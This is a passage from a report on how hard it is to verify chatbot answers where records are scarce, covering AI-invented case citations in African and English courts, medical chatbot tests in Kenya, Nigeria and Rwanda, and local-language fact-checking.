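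P(overruled | nothing found) = *o*(1 − *c*) / (*o*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *o*)

If courts have overruled one cited case in 20, a search that finds no overruling in a source with 99% of later judgments lowers the risk that a cited case has been overruled to about 1 in 1,900. If the source has only half of later judgments, the risk falls to about 1 in 39. These figures are illustrative and assume that the reader would recognise an overruling on finding one. Some commercial publishers sell citators, which record how later courts have treated each case. Without one, a reader has to search the later judgments directly.

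Statutes raise the same problem. A reader needs either a consolidation (an edition with all amendments up to a certain date) or every amendment published since the original act. The Mail & Guardian's *Access to the law is key to Africa’s future* (2015) reported that the available consolidations were from 1991 in Seychelles, 2000 in Uganda and 2006 in Zambia. A reader who began with the Seychelles edition in 2015 had 24 years of amendments to trace. Some of these collections have since improved, but the work is the same wherever the latest consolidation is old. One search might expose an invented act, but finding a single changed subsection could mean going through years of gazettes.

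The last question, whether a case binds the court, also matters more where local judgments are hard to find. In interviews in Ghana in 2019, mySociety found that lawyers still relied heavily on international law and older British common law, and had not developed a preference for Ghanaian cases. English judgments are easy to find online, and a chatbot may quote one accurately. But a modern English ruling does not bind a Ghanaian court, which may have decided the point differently in an unpublished judgment.

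### Access to judgments, statutes and gazettes

The judges in *Ayinde* listed the sources lawyers should use to check AI research: the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. They said a lack of textbooks or subscriptions in the barrister's chambers would be little excuse. She could have searched the National Archives' website for free or visited the library of her Inn of Court, the professional society she belonged to.

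Lawyers in many African countries have neither option. AfricanLII, which supports free legal websites across the continent, assesses access to legal material in its African Law Index. According to Nyehita's *Right to Access Legal Information in Africa* (2023), the index covers legislation, case law and government gazettes in 55 countries. It rates whether this material is public, free, openly licensed, up to date and machine-readable.

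As of December 2023, Kenya ranked first with 93%, followed by Namibia with 89% and Uganda with 83%. Nineteen countries gave open access to more than one kind of material, including eight that gave access to all three. Another 14 gave access to one kind, and 21 to none, which leaves one country unaccounted for. By these counts, about 85% of countries did not give open access to all three. Laws.Africa gives an undated figure of over 90%, which may come from another edition of the index or a stricter definition.

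The index rates how openly a country publishes its law, so Kenya's score of 96% for case law does not mean that 96% of Kenyan judgments are online. Tanzania and South Africa are among the eight countries with a full set, and in both countries people have searched at length for cases that turned out not to exist.

mySociety traced how a gazette reached Ghana's free legal website. A staff member paid cash for a paper copy at the government press in central Accra, travelled 45 minutes to the University of Ghana, paid for a scan and returned to the office to upload it. This could take half a day. The press already made a digital copy of each document before printing it, but did not supply it to the website.

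Judgments reached the website only if judges or other contacts sent them, and many judges did not know it existed. Much of the country's case law remained unpublished. Lawyers could pay for other databases, but yearly updates to one offline collection cost $300, and a day's access to parts of a foreign database cost $29.95, with a limit of five downloads. These details are from early 2019, so prices and procedures may have changed.

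A larger survey by AfricanLII in July 2021 reached 1,770 users of free legal websites in several African countries. Fifty-five percent had used the sites to prepare court submissions in the previous six months. Respondents most often asked for better search, and many wrote that landmark cases were missing. Poor search and missing records can both make a genuine case look invented. The survey could not include lawyers who had no internet connection or had never heard of the sites, so it probably understates the difficulty of finding cases.

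Even judges sometimes lack the official record. Judge Rezine Mzikamanda's 2009 ruling in *Masangano v Attorney General*, an important case on prisoners' rights in Malawi, refers to *Moyo*, a landmark judgment from the same division of the court earlier that year. Nobody had published *Moyo*. Public law reporting in Malawi had stopped years before, and electronic publication was only beginning. According to the Mail & Guardian, the judge cited a blog by the Southern Africa Litigation Centre, which had taken part in the case as an advocate.

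The blog's account was accurate, but it described the centre's own role rather than the court's reasoning. It was therefore much better evidence that *Moyo* existed (the first of the five questions) than of exactly what the court had held (the third). A lawyer who wanted to challenge that reading of *Moyo* would have had no published text to quote.

### Searches in Papua New Guinea, Tanzania and South Africa

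In Papua New Guinea, a lawyer blamed gaps in online records when a judge could not find the cases she had cited. The National Court's *Gilmai v Tol* (2025) concerned a housing manager in the city of Lae whose employer, a public corporation, had suspended him without pay for about 18 months. He had no lawyer, and he had only a short adjournment to read the written submissions that the corporation's lawyer handed over at the hearing on 8 May 2025. In them, she argued that he had used the wrong procedure and summarised four cases in support. The references looked ordinary. One gave a page in the Papua New Guinea Law Reports, and the others resembled the numbers of real judgments.

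After the hearing, Justice Collier searched for the cases on PacLII, a free database of Pacific law, and on vLex, a commercial one, but found none of them. At about 2pm, she had a court officer ask the lawyer for copies by 4.30pm. The lawyer replied by text at 2.06pm that she was about to board a flight, and that the cases were not online but appeared in textbooks on administrative law. At 5.41pm, the officer served an order requiring her to appear the next morning. At 3.13am, the lawyer emailed the judge's chambers to admit that the cases had come from ChatGPT and that she had not looked for them on PacLII or vLex.

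The two database searches could not have disproved the lawyer's first explanation, because some real cases appear in textbooks but not online. To disprove it directly, the judge would have had to search every relevant textbook. She instead asked for copies of the cases, which shifted the work to the person who claimed to know them. A lawyer who has read a case in a textbook can at least name the book. This method depends on a judge's power to set a deadline and order someone to appear, so it doesn't help a tenant who reads about a case in a chatbot's answer and can ask only the chatbot for a copy.

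The lawyer's legal argument was correct. Justice Collier found a real judgment, *Keko v Barrick*, that supported it. The lawyer had also attached another to her email, *Madang Timbers v Wasa*, a case in which she had appeared. The judge dismissed the manager's claim under the real law, but did not make him pay the corporation's costs. She sent her decision to the country's law society for investigation and ordered the lawyer to explain why the court should not charge her with contempt. She wrote that her judgment would have "promulgated a complete falsehood" if she had copied the invented cases into it. Later readers would then have found those cases in an official source.

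The Citizen's *Tanzanian lawyer suspended for misleading court with fake cases* (2026) reports that Principal Judge Mustafa Siyani was drafting a ruling in Dodoma when he tried to look up two cases cited by a church's advocate. The advocate had attributed both to the Court of Appeal, Tanzania's highest court. The judge found neither online nor in the law reports, and the search extended to two distant court offices. On the cited page, page 45 of the second volume for 1986, he found a different case, *Joseph John Makune v Republic*. As with the neutral citation in *Ayinde*, this showed that the reference was wrong without the need for a complete collection of judgments.

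It did not rule out a real case with a wrong reference. On 4 August 2026, the judge ordered the advocate to produce copies of the judgments by 11 August. The advocate searched various sources and contacted the court registries in Mwanza and Musoma, where the judgments had supposedly been delivered, but could not produce either one. He admitted taking the cases from the internet and said he had not meant to mislead the court. On 3 September, the judge concluded that AI had probably generated them, suspended the advocate for six months and ordered him to publish an apology in Swahili and English. In 2025, the High Court had imposed no penalty on a lawyer who cited six nonexistent cases, and the judge thought this leniency had failed.

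In the South African case *Mavundla v MEC*, in which a mayor sought permission to appeal, the judge had better records but still needed several people's help. The law firm Michalsons gives the case's neutral citation as [2025] ZAKZPHC 2. Moonstone's *AI in legal research under scrutiny after fake case citations* (2025) reports that the mayor's lawyers filed a notice on 6 September 2024 that cited nine cases. At the hearing, their advocate relied on one called *Pieterse v The Public Protector*.

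Judge Elsje-Marié Bezuidenhout could not find *Pieterse* in either of two major series of law reports or on SAFLII, the free South African database. She wondered whether she had written the reference down wrongly. Cape Argus (2025) quotes her as saying that she checked her notes and asked the court's chief stenographer to listen to the recording, which confirmed the reference. She then asked two court researchers to look up all nine cases, and they found only two. Moonstone reports that one of those had an incorrect citation, while Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Fictional citations, real consequences* (2025) reports that the lawyers had cited both defectively.

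The judge emailed the advocate on 18 September to ask for copies. In court two days later, the trainee who had drafted the notice said that the cases came from law journals on a university website, but she could not name the journals. The judge suggested fetching the reports from the court library. The head of the law firm returned to say that the library charged for copies and he was unwilling to pay. On 25 September, he admitted that the firm had no access to the South African Law Reports and that he had relied on Google. The opposing advocate had looked for only the first one or two cases. When he couldn't find them, he waited to see whether the mayor's side would rely on them.

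As an experiment, the judge also asked ChatGPT about the *Pieterse* citation. ChatGPT wrongly answered that the case existed and dealt with the point for which the lawyers had cited it. A user who checked a chatbot's answer this way would have become more confident in an invented case.

In her ruling of 8 January 2025, the judge wrote that the search had consumed "an inordinate amount of legal and judicial resources". She ordered the firm to pay for the extra hearings and referred the matter to the profession's regulator. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr, a South African law firm, notes that genuine authorities are normally easy to find in the three collections she searched. The absence of the cited cases was therefore stronger evidence that they did not exist than it would have been in a country that publishes few of its judgments. The court still gave the lawyers several opportunities to produce the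 cases.

### What the dates measure

The dates give a rough measure of how long a false citation can occupy a court.

| Case | Invented cases | First query | Ruling on the lawyer's conduct | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gilmai v Tol*, Papua New Guinea | 4 | 8 May 2025 | 9 May 2025 | 1 |
| Tanzanian suspension | 2 | 4 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 30 |
| *Mavundla*, South Africa | 7 | 18 September 2024 | 8 January 2025 | 112 |
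| *Ayinde*, England | 5 | 4 February 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 122 |

The longest delay was in England, which had the most accessible records of the four, so elapsed days are a poor measure of how much work missing records add. By 18 February, two weeks after the first query, Haringey's solicitor had reported that the five cases did not exist. But on 5 March, the claimant's side called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. A judge heard the dispute over costs on 3 April and ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. Two more judges then considered the lawyers' conduct in May and June. The Papua New Guinean case took a day because the judge set a deadline of two and a half hours and the lawyer confessed overnight.

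We can learn more about the records from the number of places and people involved in a check. In England, the barrister could have checked all five cases on one free website. The Tanzanian search involved online sources, old law reports and two registries. In South Africa, the court had good collections, but the law firm had no access to the main reports, so the judge and her staff did work that the firm should have done before filing.

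In all four cases, most of the burden fell on people other than the lawyer who had skipped the check. In England it fell first on the opposing side, and in the other three countries judges or court staff did most of the searching.

### When a genuine case looks invented

Missing records make it easier to defend an invented case, because "it isn't online" is a believable explanation, and harder to defend a genuine case that nobody has published. None of the four rulings describes a court rejecting a genuine case as fake. The closest example is *Mavundla*, where court researchers identified the two real cases despite their faulty citations.

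In Ovcharov's audit of Ukrainian legal answers, almost all the citations that at first looked fabricated turned out to be genuine. They were citations to statute articles, which could later be confirmed in a registry of legislation. An unpublished judgment might have no second source to check against.

A related distrust appeared in interviews in Ghana, where a law librarian told mySociety that people worry that cases they find online "are not genuine cases that they can cite". The librarian traced this to an incident in 1990, when a court discovered that someone had edited a case. The concern predates today's chatbots, and was that someone might have altered a real judgment rather than invented one. Lawyers were still avoiding online copies almost 30 years after the incident. In AfricanLII's survey, however, 72% of users agreed that their legal website was trustworthy, though people who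 distrust these sites are less likely to use them.

The Malawian judgment in *Moyo* shows how hard it could be to tell a real but unpublished judgment from an invented one. If an advocate had cited it in 2009 to a judge who had never heard of it, a search would have found no published judgment, and the advocate could truthfully have said that the case was not online. The lawyer in *Gilmai v Tol* gave the same explanation for cases that did not exist.

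The advocate in *Moyo* would have had other ways to prove that the cited case existed. A genuine judgment comes from a proceeding with a file number, parties, lawyers and a judge, and the court registry may still hold the text. But getting a copy could require a journey, a fee and more time than the hearing allows. An advocate with a poor client might drop the citation instead, especially if judges have become suspicious of any authority they can't find. A ruling would not mention a precedent the advocate decided not to cite, so this harm could be common without appearing in any published judgment.

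## Checking a medical claim

A chatbot's answer about health often cites nothing, whereas even a false legal citation gives the reader something to look up. One answer can also contain claims that must be checked against very different records. If a nurse in northern Nigeria asks about a feverish child, for example, the chatbot might explain how malaria affects the blood, recommend a drug, assume that the clinic stocks it, describe malaria as common in the area and overlook an allergy noted in the child's file.

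### Which record settles which claim

| Claim | Example | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| General biology | Malaria parasites infect red blood cells | International research literature |
| Recommended treatment | The first-line malaria drug in Nigeria | National treatment guideline |
| Availability of a drug | Whether a clinic may dispense it and has it | Drug register for approval, stock list for supply |
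| How common a disease is | New cervical cancer cases in a district | Disease registry or death registration |
| A patient's history | Whether the child has reacted to a drug before | Clinic file |

A nurse in Kano can check a claim about general biology against the same literature as a nurse in London, if both can get past the paywalls. The other records needed to check a medical claim are local, and a stock list or clinic file may exist in only one building.

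Medical advice can match the guidelines and still be unusable at the patient's clinic. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations in which Kenyan clinicians had asked an AI assistant for advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. When it was inappropriate, this was often because the clinic could not perform a suggested test or the drug was not on the local formulary, the list of medicines its prescribers use.

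Even general biology can depend on place. The assistant flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, but lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Checking the reading against a textbook threshold for people living near the coast would have seemed to confirm the mistake.

If the clinician gives the model a patient's notes, checking the history means checking that the answer is faithful to those notes. Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers found eight answers that contradicted the notes. In one, the model wrote that the patient had no signs of dehydration, though the clinician had recorded nothing about hydration. Anyone who has the notes can find such an error, but a patient who has moved between clinics may have no complete file.

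### The first-line malaria drug in Nigeria

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) marks chatbot answers against national guidance from Nigeria's malaria programme. The guidance requires a test to confirm malaria before treatment. Its first-choice treatment is artemisinin-based combination therapy, which pairs an artemisinin drug with a second medicine. For falciparum malaria, the most dangerous form, it prohibits chloroquine and artemisinin tablets taken alone.

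A nurse who has this guidance can refute an answer that recommends chloroquine. An answer that recommends "artemisinin tablets" is easier to accept by mistake, because it names the right family of drugs but omits the second medicine. If the answer names a particular combination, the nurse has to find it in the guideline's list and check that it suits the patient's age and the severity of the illness. Like a numbered legal code, a guideline's list of recommended drugs is complete, so a drug missing from the current list is not recommended.

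The nurse needs the current Nigerian edition. Nigeria once used chloroquine as its standard treatment, and doctors elsewhere still prescribe it for some other forms of malaria, so a search could turn up a genuine document that supports the wrong answer.

Asking a colleague is quicker but less reliable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that baseline adherence to national guidelines in Kenya was about 40%. Common practice can differ from recommended practice, so a colleague may confirm an outdated answer in good faith.

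### Cervical cancer cases in a district without a registry

Suppose a health officer asks a chatbot how many women in a district developed cervical cancer last year, and it answers 60. The officer could check this figure against a population-based cancer registry if the district had one. Such a registry gathers every new diagnosis among an area's residents from hospitals, laboratories and death certificates.

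The officer may find partial records, such as a hospital's pathology logbook. The logbook lists women whose biopsies confirmed cancer, but it may include patients from other districts, and it omits women who never had a biopsy. If it contains 25 new cases among the district's residents, the officer can reject an answer of 10 but cannot choose between 30, 60 and 90. Death records would not give the number of new cases either, since they omit survivors and include women who fell ill in earlier years.

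Many countries have poor death records. Countries reported a cause to WHO for about 21 million deaths in 2023, but only about 15 million of these had a detailed code from the International Classification of Diseases, and some of those codes gave only an ill-defined cause. By WHO's standards, only a third of countries have good mortality data, and in roughly half the data are poor, very poor or missing.

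The phrase "last year" makes the question harder still, because even a country with good records may not have last year's figures ready. According to the North Africa Post's report on the same WHO statistics, only 18% of countries submit mortality data within a year, and 32% have never submitted any data on causes of death.

The chatbot's answer of 60 therefore remains unresolved. It could be right, but the officer has no count to compare it with.

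### When an estimate becomes the reference

Where nobody has counted, people usually turn to a modelled estimate. GLOBOCAN, produced by WHO's cancer research agency, estimates cancer cases and deaths for each country. If a country has no suitable registry, GLOBOCAN's statisticians may use rates from neighbouring countries or estimate cases from deaths. The Global Burden of Disease, a research programme led from the University of Washington, fills gaps with statistical models that draw on data from other places and years.

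Such estimates are valuable for planning, but comparing a chatbot's answer with one of them means comparing two inferences. The error that matters has two parts:

claim − truth = (claim − estimate) + (estimate − truth)

The officer can calculate only the first part. If the chatbot and the estimate both give 60 cases and the true number is 90, the check shows no error, although the chatbot's answer is 30 too low.

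The officer also has to assume that the district resembles the country to get a district figure from a national estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the district has 200,000 women and one model puts the national rate at 30 new cases per 100,000 women a year, which gives 60 cases. If another model puts the rate at 20, the expected number is 40, and the chatbot's answer of 60 looks 50% too high. Even if the rate of 30 were exactly right, the yearly count would vary by chance, falling between roughly 45 and 75 in most years.

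A chatbot's figure may also match GLOBOCAN's because the chatbot learned it from its training text, in which case the match shows only that it repeated the figure correctly. The officer can instead check a narrower claim, such as "GLOBOCAN estimates 30 cases per 100,000 women". The published estimate is enough to verify or refute that claim, but not to establish how many women fell ill.

Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, but WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. The larger figure includes deaths from unreported infections and from disrupted health services. A test that uses one figure as its answer key would mark a chatbot wrong for giving the other, even if the question did not specify which figure to give.

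### Who sets the answer key

Researchers who test models on medical questions also have to choose a reference to check the answers against. Many use existing questions, which saves money, but those questions may reflect another country's medical practice.

*Better to Ask in English* (2023), an early study, tested chatbots on health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, using three existing expert-annotated datasets. It found a pronounced disparity between the languages. The models are now old, and the test did not use national guidelines from Hindi-speaking places.

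Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, ran a much larger test of this kind. They machine-translated existing medical questions, had medical experts check samples, and tested 56 models in 12 languages. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 77% overall. Nearly all the models did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the original English or Spanish.

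Translation makes the comparison between languages fair, because every model is tested on the same questions with the same correct answers. But it also carries over the original answer key. A model that does well in Yoruba can interpret medical questions in that language, but it might still recommend a drug that Nigeria prohibits.

Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) instead collected questions from African contributors for *AfriMed-QA*. *KGARevion* (2024), which used the dataset to test a medical AI system, describes 15,275 items from over 500 clinical and non-clinical contributors in 16 countries, covering 32 specialties. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists multiple-choice scores from 67% to 86% for various models.

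*KGARevion* argues that its model could not have seen the questions in training, because they came from health systems whose data are not online. The wording may well have been new to the model, but textbooks everywhere cover much of the medicine. A question meant for use across Africa also has to avoid points on which national guidelines differ, and those are the points a nurse most needs to check locally.

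Two projects in India brought the evaluation of chatbots' health answers closer to users. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a health chatbot test built around the needs of Indian communities. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses* (2026), Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues asked gynaecologists to rate answers about pregnancy from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, using their own judgement as the standard. The gynaecologists rated Gemini's answers the most accurate and coherent in Telugu, a language of southern India.

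### A low error score in Burmese

How researchers score the answers matters as much as who wrote the key. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, put 99 questions about mpox, a viral disease, to four models in Burmese. They do not identify who wrote the reference answers or which guideline those answers follow. Software compared each response with the reference and labelled it as agreeing, contradicting or neutral. They then calculated

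hallucination rate = contradictions / all labelled responses

The rates ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on the model and the instructions. With no examples in the prompt, the smallest model, SeaLLM, had the lowest rate (5%), compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5.

SeaLLM's rate was low partly because between 40% and 50% of its answers were very generic, and vague answers count as neutral. Asked who was most at risk of catching mpox, one model replied that it was "diseases, symptoms, and other disease contacts". A reader would notice that this makes no sense. Another reply was the fluent but false claim that children cannot catch mpox, which a parent could easily believe. Children can catch it and may become more seriously ill than adults.

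The software was also unreliable. In a companion test with 50 general questions in Armenian, it labelled 17 of Gemini's answers as contradictions, but people judged them true. One of these answers named the same city as the answer key. The Burmese rates could therefore be too high or too low and are not a sound basis for ranking the models.

### Hausa answers marked against Nigerian guidelines

Unusually, Gabriel and colleagues took the answer key for their test from the guidelines of the country concerned. They wrote 12 questions in English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria, on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Some described emergencies, such as a child with malaria who cannot drink. Others invited a dangerous answer by asking, for example, whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well can stop treatment after two months, when the guideline requires six.

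Researchers tested five small models that can run offline on an ordinary computer, and one frontier model from Google. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored the 128 responses, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for an actively harmful one.

| Models | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The small models' knowledge of these diseases was mostly adequate in English, and the frontier model could give good answers in Hausa, but the small models failed in Hausa. Two of them had extra medical training, but it did not help them in Hausa.

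The exact scores are uncertain because there were so few answers. The second rater gave the small models +0.18 in Hausa instead of −0.03, which is still far below the frontier model. The raters also disagreed about harm. One counted an unintelligible reply to an emergency as harmful because the patient would not learn to seek urgent care, while the other often did not. The share of the small models' Hausa answers labelled harmful fell from 38% to 25% after the researchers adopted a common rule.

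Some failures were obvious, such as answers in Swahili or no answer at all. Fluent, confident advice that contradicts the guideline is more dangerous. A poor connection can make errors more likely, because it leads someone to use an offline model, and harder to catch, because they may also be unable to open the guideline online.

### Local experts as the reference

Many everyday questions have no single correct answer to check against. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions in Rwanda from 101 community health workers, who provide basic care in their own communities. Expert reviewers rated the answers that five models and local nurses and doctors gave to about 500 of these questions, using 11 criteria that included fit with the local context. The best models, Gemini 2 and GPT-4o,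 averaged about 4.5 out of 5. The four models that produced usable Kinyarwanda scored only 0.15 points lower in that language than in English.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and clinicians on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Six family physicians practising in Kenya rated the answers without being told whether a model or a clinician had written them. The test was in English, the language of nursing education and clinical guidelines in Kenya, so it measured local medical knowledge rather than the ability to answer in a local language.

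The main tests differ considerably in where their standard came from:

| Test | Did local clinicians set the standard? | Did a national guideline? |
|---|---|---|
| *Better to Ask in English* | No, existing expert-annotated datasets | No |
| Yang and colleagues, 12 languages | No, existing English and Spanish datasets | No |
| Olatunji and colleagues, pan-African | Partly, contributors in 16 countries | No single guideline |
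| Bhanusree and colleagues, Telugu | Yes, gynaecologists' ratings | Not directly |
| Trivedi and colleagues, Burmese | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gabriel and colleagues, Hausa | Hausa speakers applied the standard | Yes, Nigeria's |
| Rutunda and colleagues, Rwanda | Yes, expert ratings | Only through the raters |
| Mwaniki and colleagues, Kenya | Yes, physicians' ratings | Only through the raters |

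Experts can consider things that a written guideline omits, such as whether a village health worker could carry out the advice, but their ratings are expensive and inconsistent. Rutunda and colleagues paid $9.17 per assessment. They calculated that even at a tenth of that price, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day.

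Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models could replace clinicians in rating answers. Claude Opus 4.1 cost about $0.12 per assessment, but its ratings were equivalent to clinicians' ratings on only 4 of the 11 criteria. None of the five models tested recognised the demographic bias that local clinicians found in some answers, and most performed worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, because their agreement with one another was only fair (average kappa 0.32).

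### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Written questions cannot show what happens when a clinician treats a patient. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an assistant called AI Consult in ordinary consultations. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without a doctor after three years of training and a year's internship.

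Agweyu and colleagues reviewed consultations from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice from GPT-4o. Reviewers found hallucinations in 50 answers (3.4%), often because the model had misread a drug name or an abbreviation. For instance, it took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision instead of "fair general condition". The reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 answers (7.8%), mostly unsuitable medicines or failures to mention an important possible diagnosis. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by this advice.

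A later version ran in the background and checked notes as the clinician typed them. Its instructions included a summary of relevant clinical guidelines. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning before continuing. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had this version with clinicians who didn't. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

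In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. Together with the percentage reductions, these figures imply that without the tool, about a third of visits had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model. Patients' own reports did not clearly improve. At follow-up, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

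Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the effect on patients in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. So the trial did not show that the assistant improved patients' health.

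The assistant did improve the written records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had used the assistant. Treatment failure was rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so there may also have been less room for improvement than at other clinics.

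### What clinicians could and could not catch

In the review of 2024 consultations, clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. In some of those 48 cases, a busy clinician may have ignored the assistant without noticing its mistake, since clinicians changed nothing after receiving the advice in 62% of all the consultations reviewed.

Clinicians also kept a potentially harmful plan in 362 consultations despite helpful guidance from the assistant. Agweyu and colleagues calculated that clinicians followed 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. That contrast may exaggerate how much the assistant misled them. When the researchers re-examined the cases labelled as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the assistant endorsing a mistaken treatment already in the clinician's notes. The harmful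 plan would then appear in the final record even if the assistant had not changed the clinician's mind.

Some errors are easy for a clinician to catch. The person who wrote "FGC" knows what it meant, and someone who works in the clinic knows which tests it offers. An omitted diagnosis is much harder to catch because there is no false statement to look up, so the clinician has to think of the missing disease independently.

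The assistant can help clinicians with the same problem in their own work. A clinical officer called Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she had heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart, a possible sign of a defect. She said she would have sent the child home on any other day, but the assistant's advice led her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed the problem.

During the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought only 284 of these decisions were justified, so good advice did not ensure a good decision. Reviewing red alerts also cannot reveal serious errors that did not trigger one.

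### Comparing errors with the care available

An error rate of 7.8% seems high for medical advice, but the reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the notes clinicians wrote before consulting the assistant. Some people therefore argue that we should compare a model's errors with those in the care patients would otherwise get, rather than with perfect care.

Models have scored higher than clinicians in tests on written cases. In Rwanda, Gemini 2 scored on average 0.83 points higher than local doctors on a five-point scale. In Kenya, physicians gave clinicians 2.86 out of 5 for following medical guidelines, and gave the five models between 4.25 and 4.72. The models also did better on the severity of possible harm. In both studies, a model's answer cost less than two cents, while a clinician's cost several dollars.

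These comparisons may overstate the models' advantage in practice. More than half of the Kenyan clinicians had less than a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand. Neither the clinicians nor the models knew the scoring criteria. Reviewers in Rwanda seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers, but a nurse with a patient waiting may need a short one. A clinician who can examine the patient also has information that a written case leaves out.

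In the 2024 consultations, after receiving advice, clinicians fully removed a risk from their original plan in 67 cases and partly removed one in 51. They fully adopted harmful advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42. The assistant seems to have helped more often than it harmed, although these counts don't weigh severity, and there was no control group. In the later trial, which had a control group, records improved but health did not clearly improve.

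Care without a language model can also include simpler tools. In 2019–2020, Penda added rule-based reminders to its electronic records. Within a year, as other quality improvements continued, its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. The reminders covered only some common conditions, and clinicians still made many other errors. But for a question that the national guideline answers clearly, such as the first-line malaria drug, it may be better to compare a chatbot with a fixed reminder than with an unaided clinician.

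The comparison can justify using a model for one group of patients and not for another. A frontier model that answers well in Hausa might give patients better advice than they could otherwise get, while a small offline model that gives harmful answers in Hausa might be worse than no advice. Clinicians in Nairobi used an English-language assistant and had laboratories and electronic records, so their results do not show which would be true in a village clinic.

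A model that prevents ten mistakes and introduces three may benefit patients as a group, but someone still needs to catch the wrong advice given to three of them. Comparing care with and without the model also requires a way to judge whether each was correct. Penda had electronic notes that outside physicians could review. In a clinic with incomplete paper files and no audits, care might be worse and AI might help more, but it would be much harder to find out whether it had helped.

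## Checking claims against local-language sources

Many public claims can't be checked against an official record in the way that a lawyer can look for a case in a law report or a nurse can look for a drug in a national guideline. The only evidence of when a factory closed or who founded a town may be in local newspapers, broadcasts and reference works. Such facts are locally embedded knowledge, meaning that their sources are mainly in the language of the community they concern.

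### Four steps of a fact-check

Suppose a politician tells a Yorùbá-language radio station in Nigeria that the state government closed 40 village schools in 1998, and a chatbot later repeats this as fact. A fact-checker would isolate the claim, look for earlier fact-checks, find evidence and decide whether the claim is true. Automated systems divide the work into much the same steps.

To isolate the claim, the fact-checker needs its exact words and must separate the checkable details (40 schools, one state, one year) from the surrounding opinions. Software does this by sorting sentences into those that need evidence and those that don't. Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, trained small models to do this in 18 languages. For example, a sentence about the size of London's economy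 needs a citation, but one about the plot of *Avatar* does not, because the film is the source. The small models did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when those models were given instructions alone or with a few examples. Models trained only on English did well on English sentences translated into other languages, but were about 20 percentage points less accurate on sentences people had written in those languages.

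The second step can make the later ones unnecessary if someone has already checked the claim, perhaps in another language. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tests this step by asking models whether a social media post and a fact-checked claim are relevant to each other, using 16,000 such pairs in 20 languages. But a claim broadcast only on local radio may never have reached a fact-checking organisation.

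A fact-checker could look for evidence about the schools by asking the education ministry for its lists, reading newspapers from 1998 or calling retired teachers. An automated system is usually limited to text it can find online.

The fact-checker then decides whether the evidence confirms the claim, refutes it or leaves it unresolved. Software can fail at this step for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which tests eight models on 1,500 claims in eight languages, describes a fault in one model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into units for the model. The tokeniser silently discarded all non-Latin script, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt was empty.

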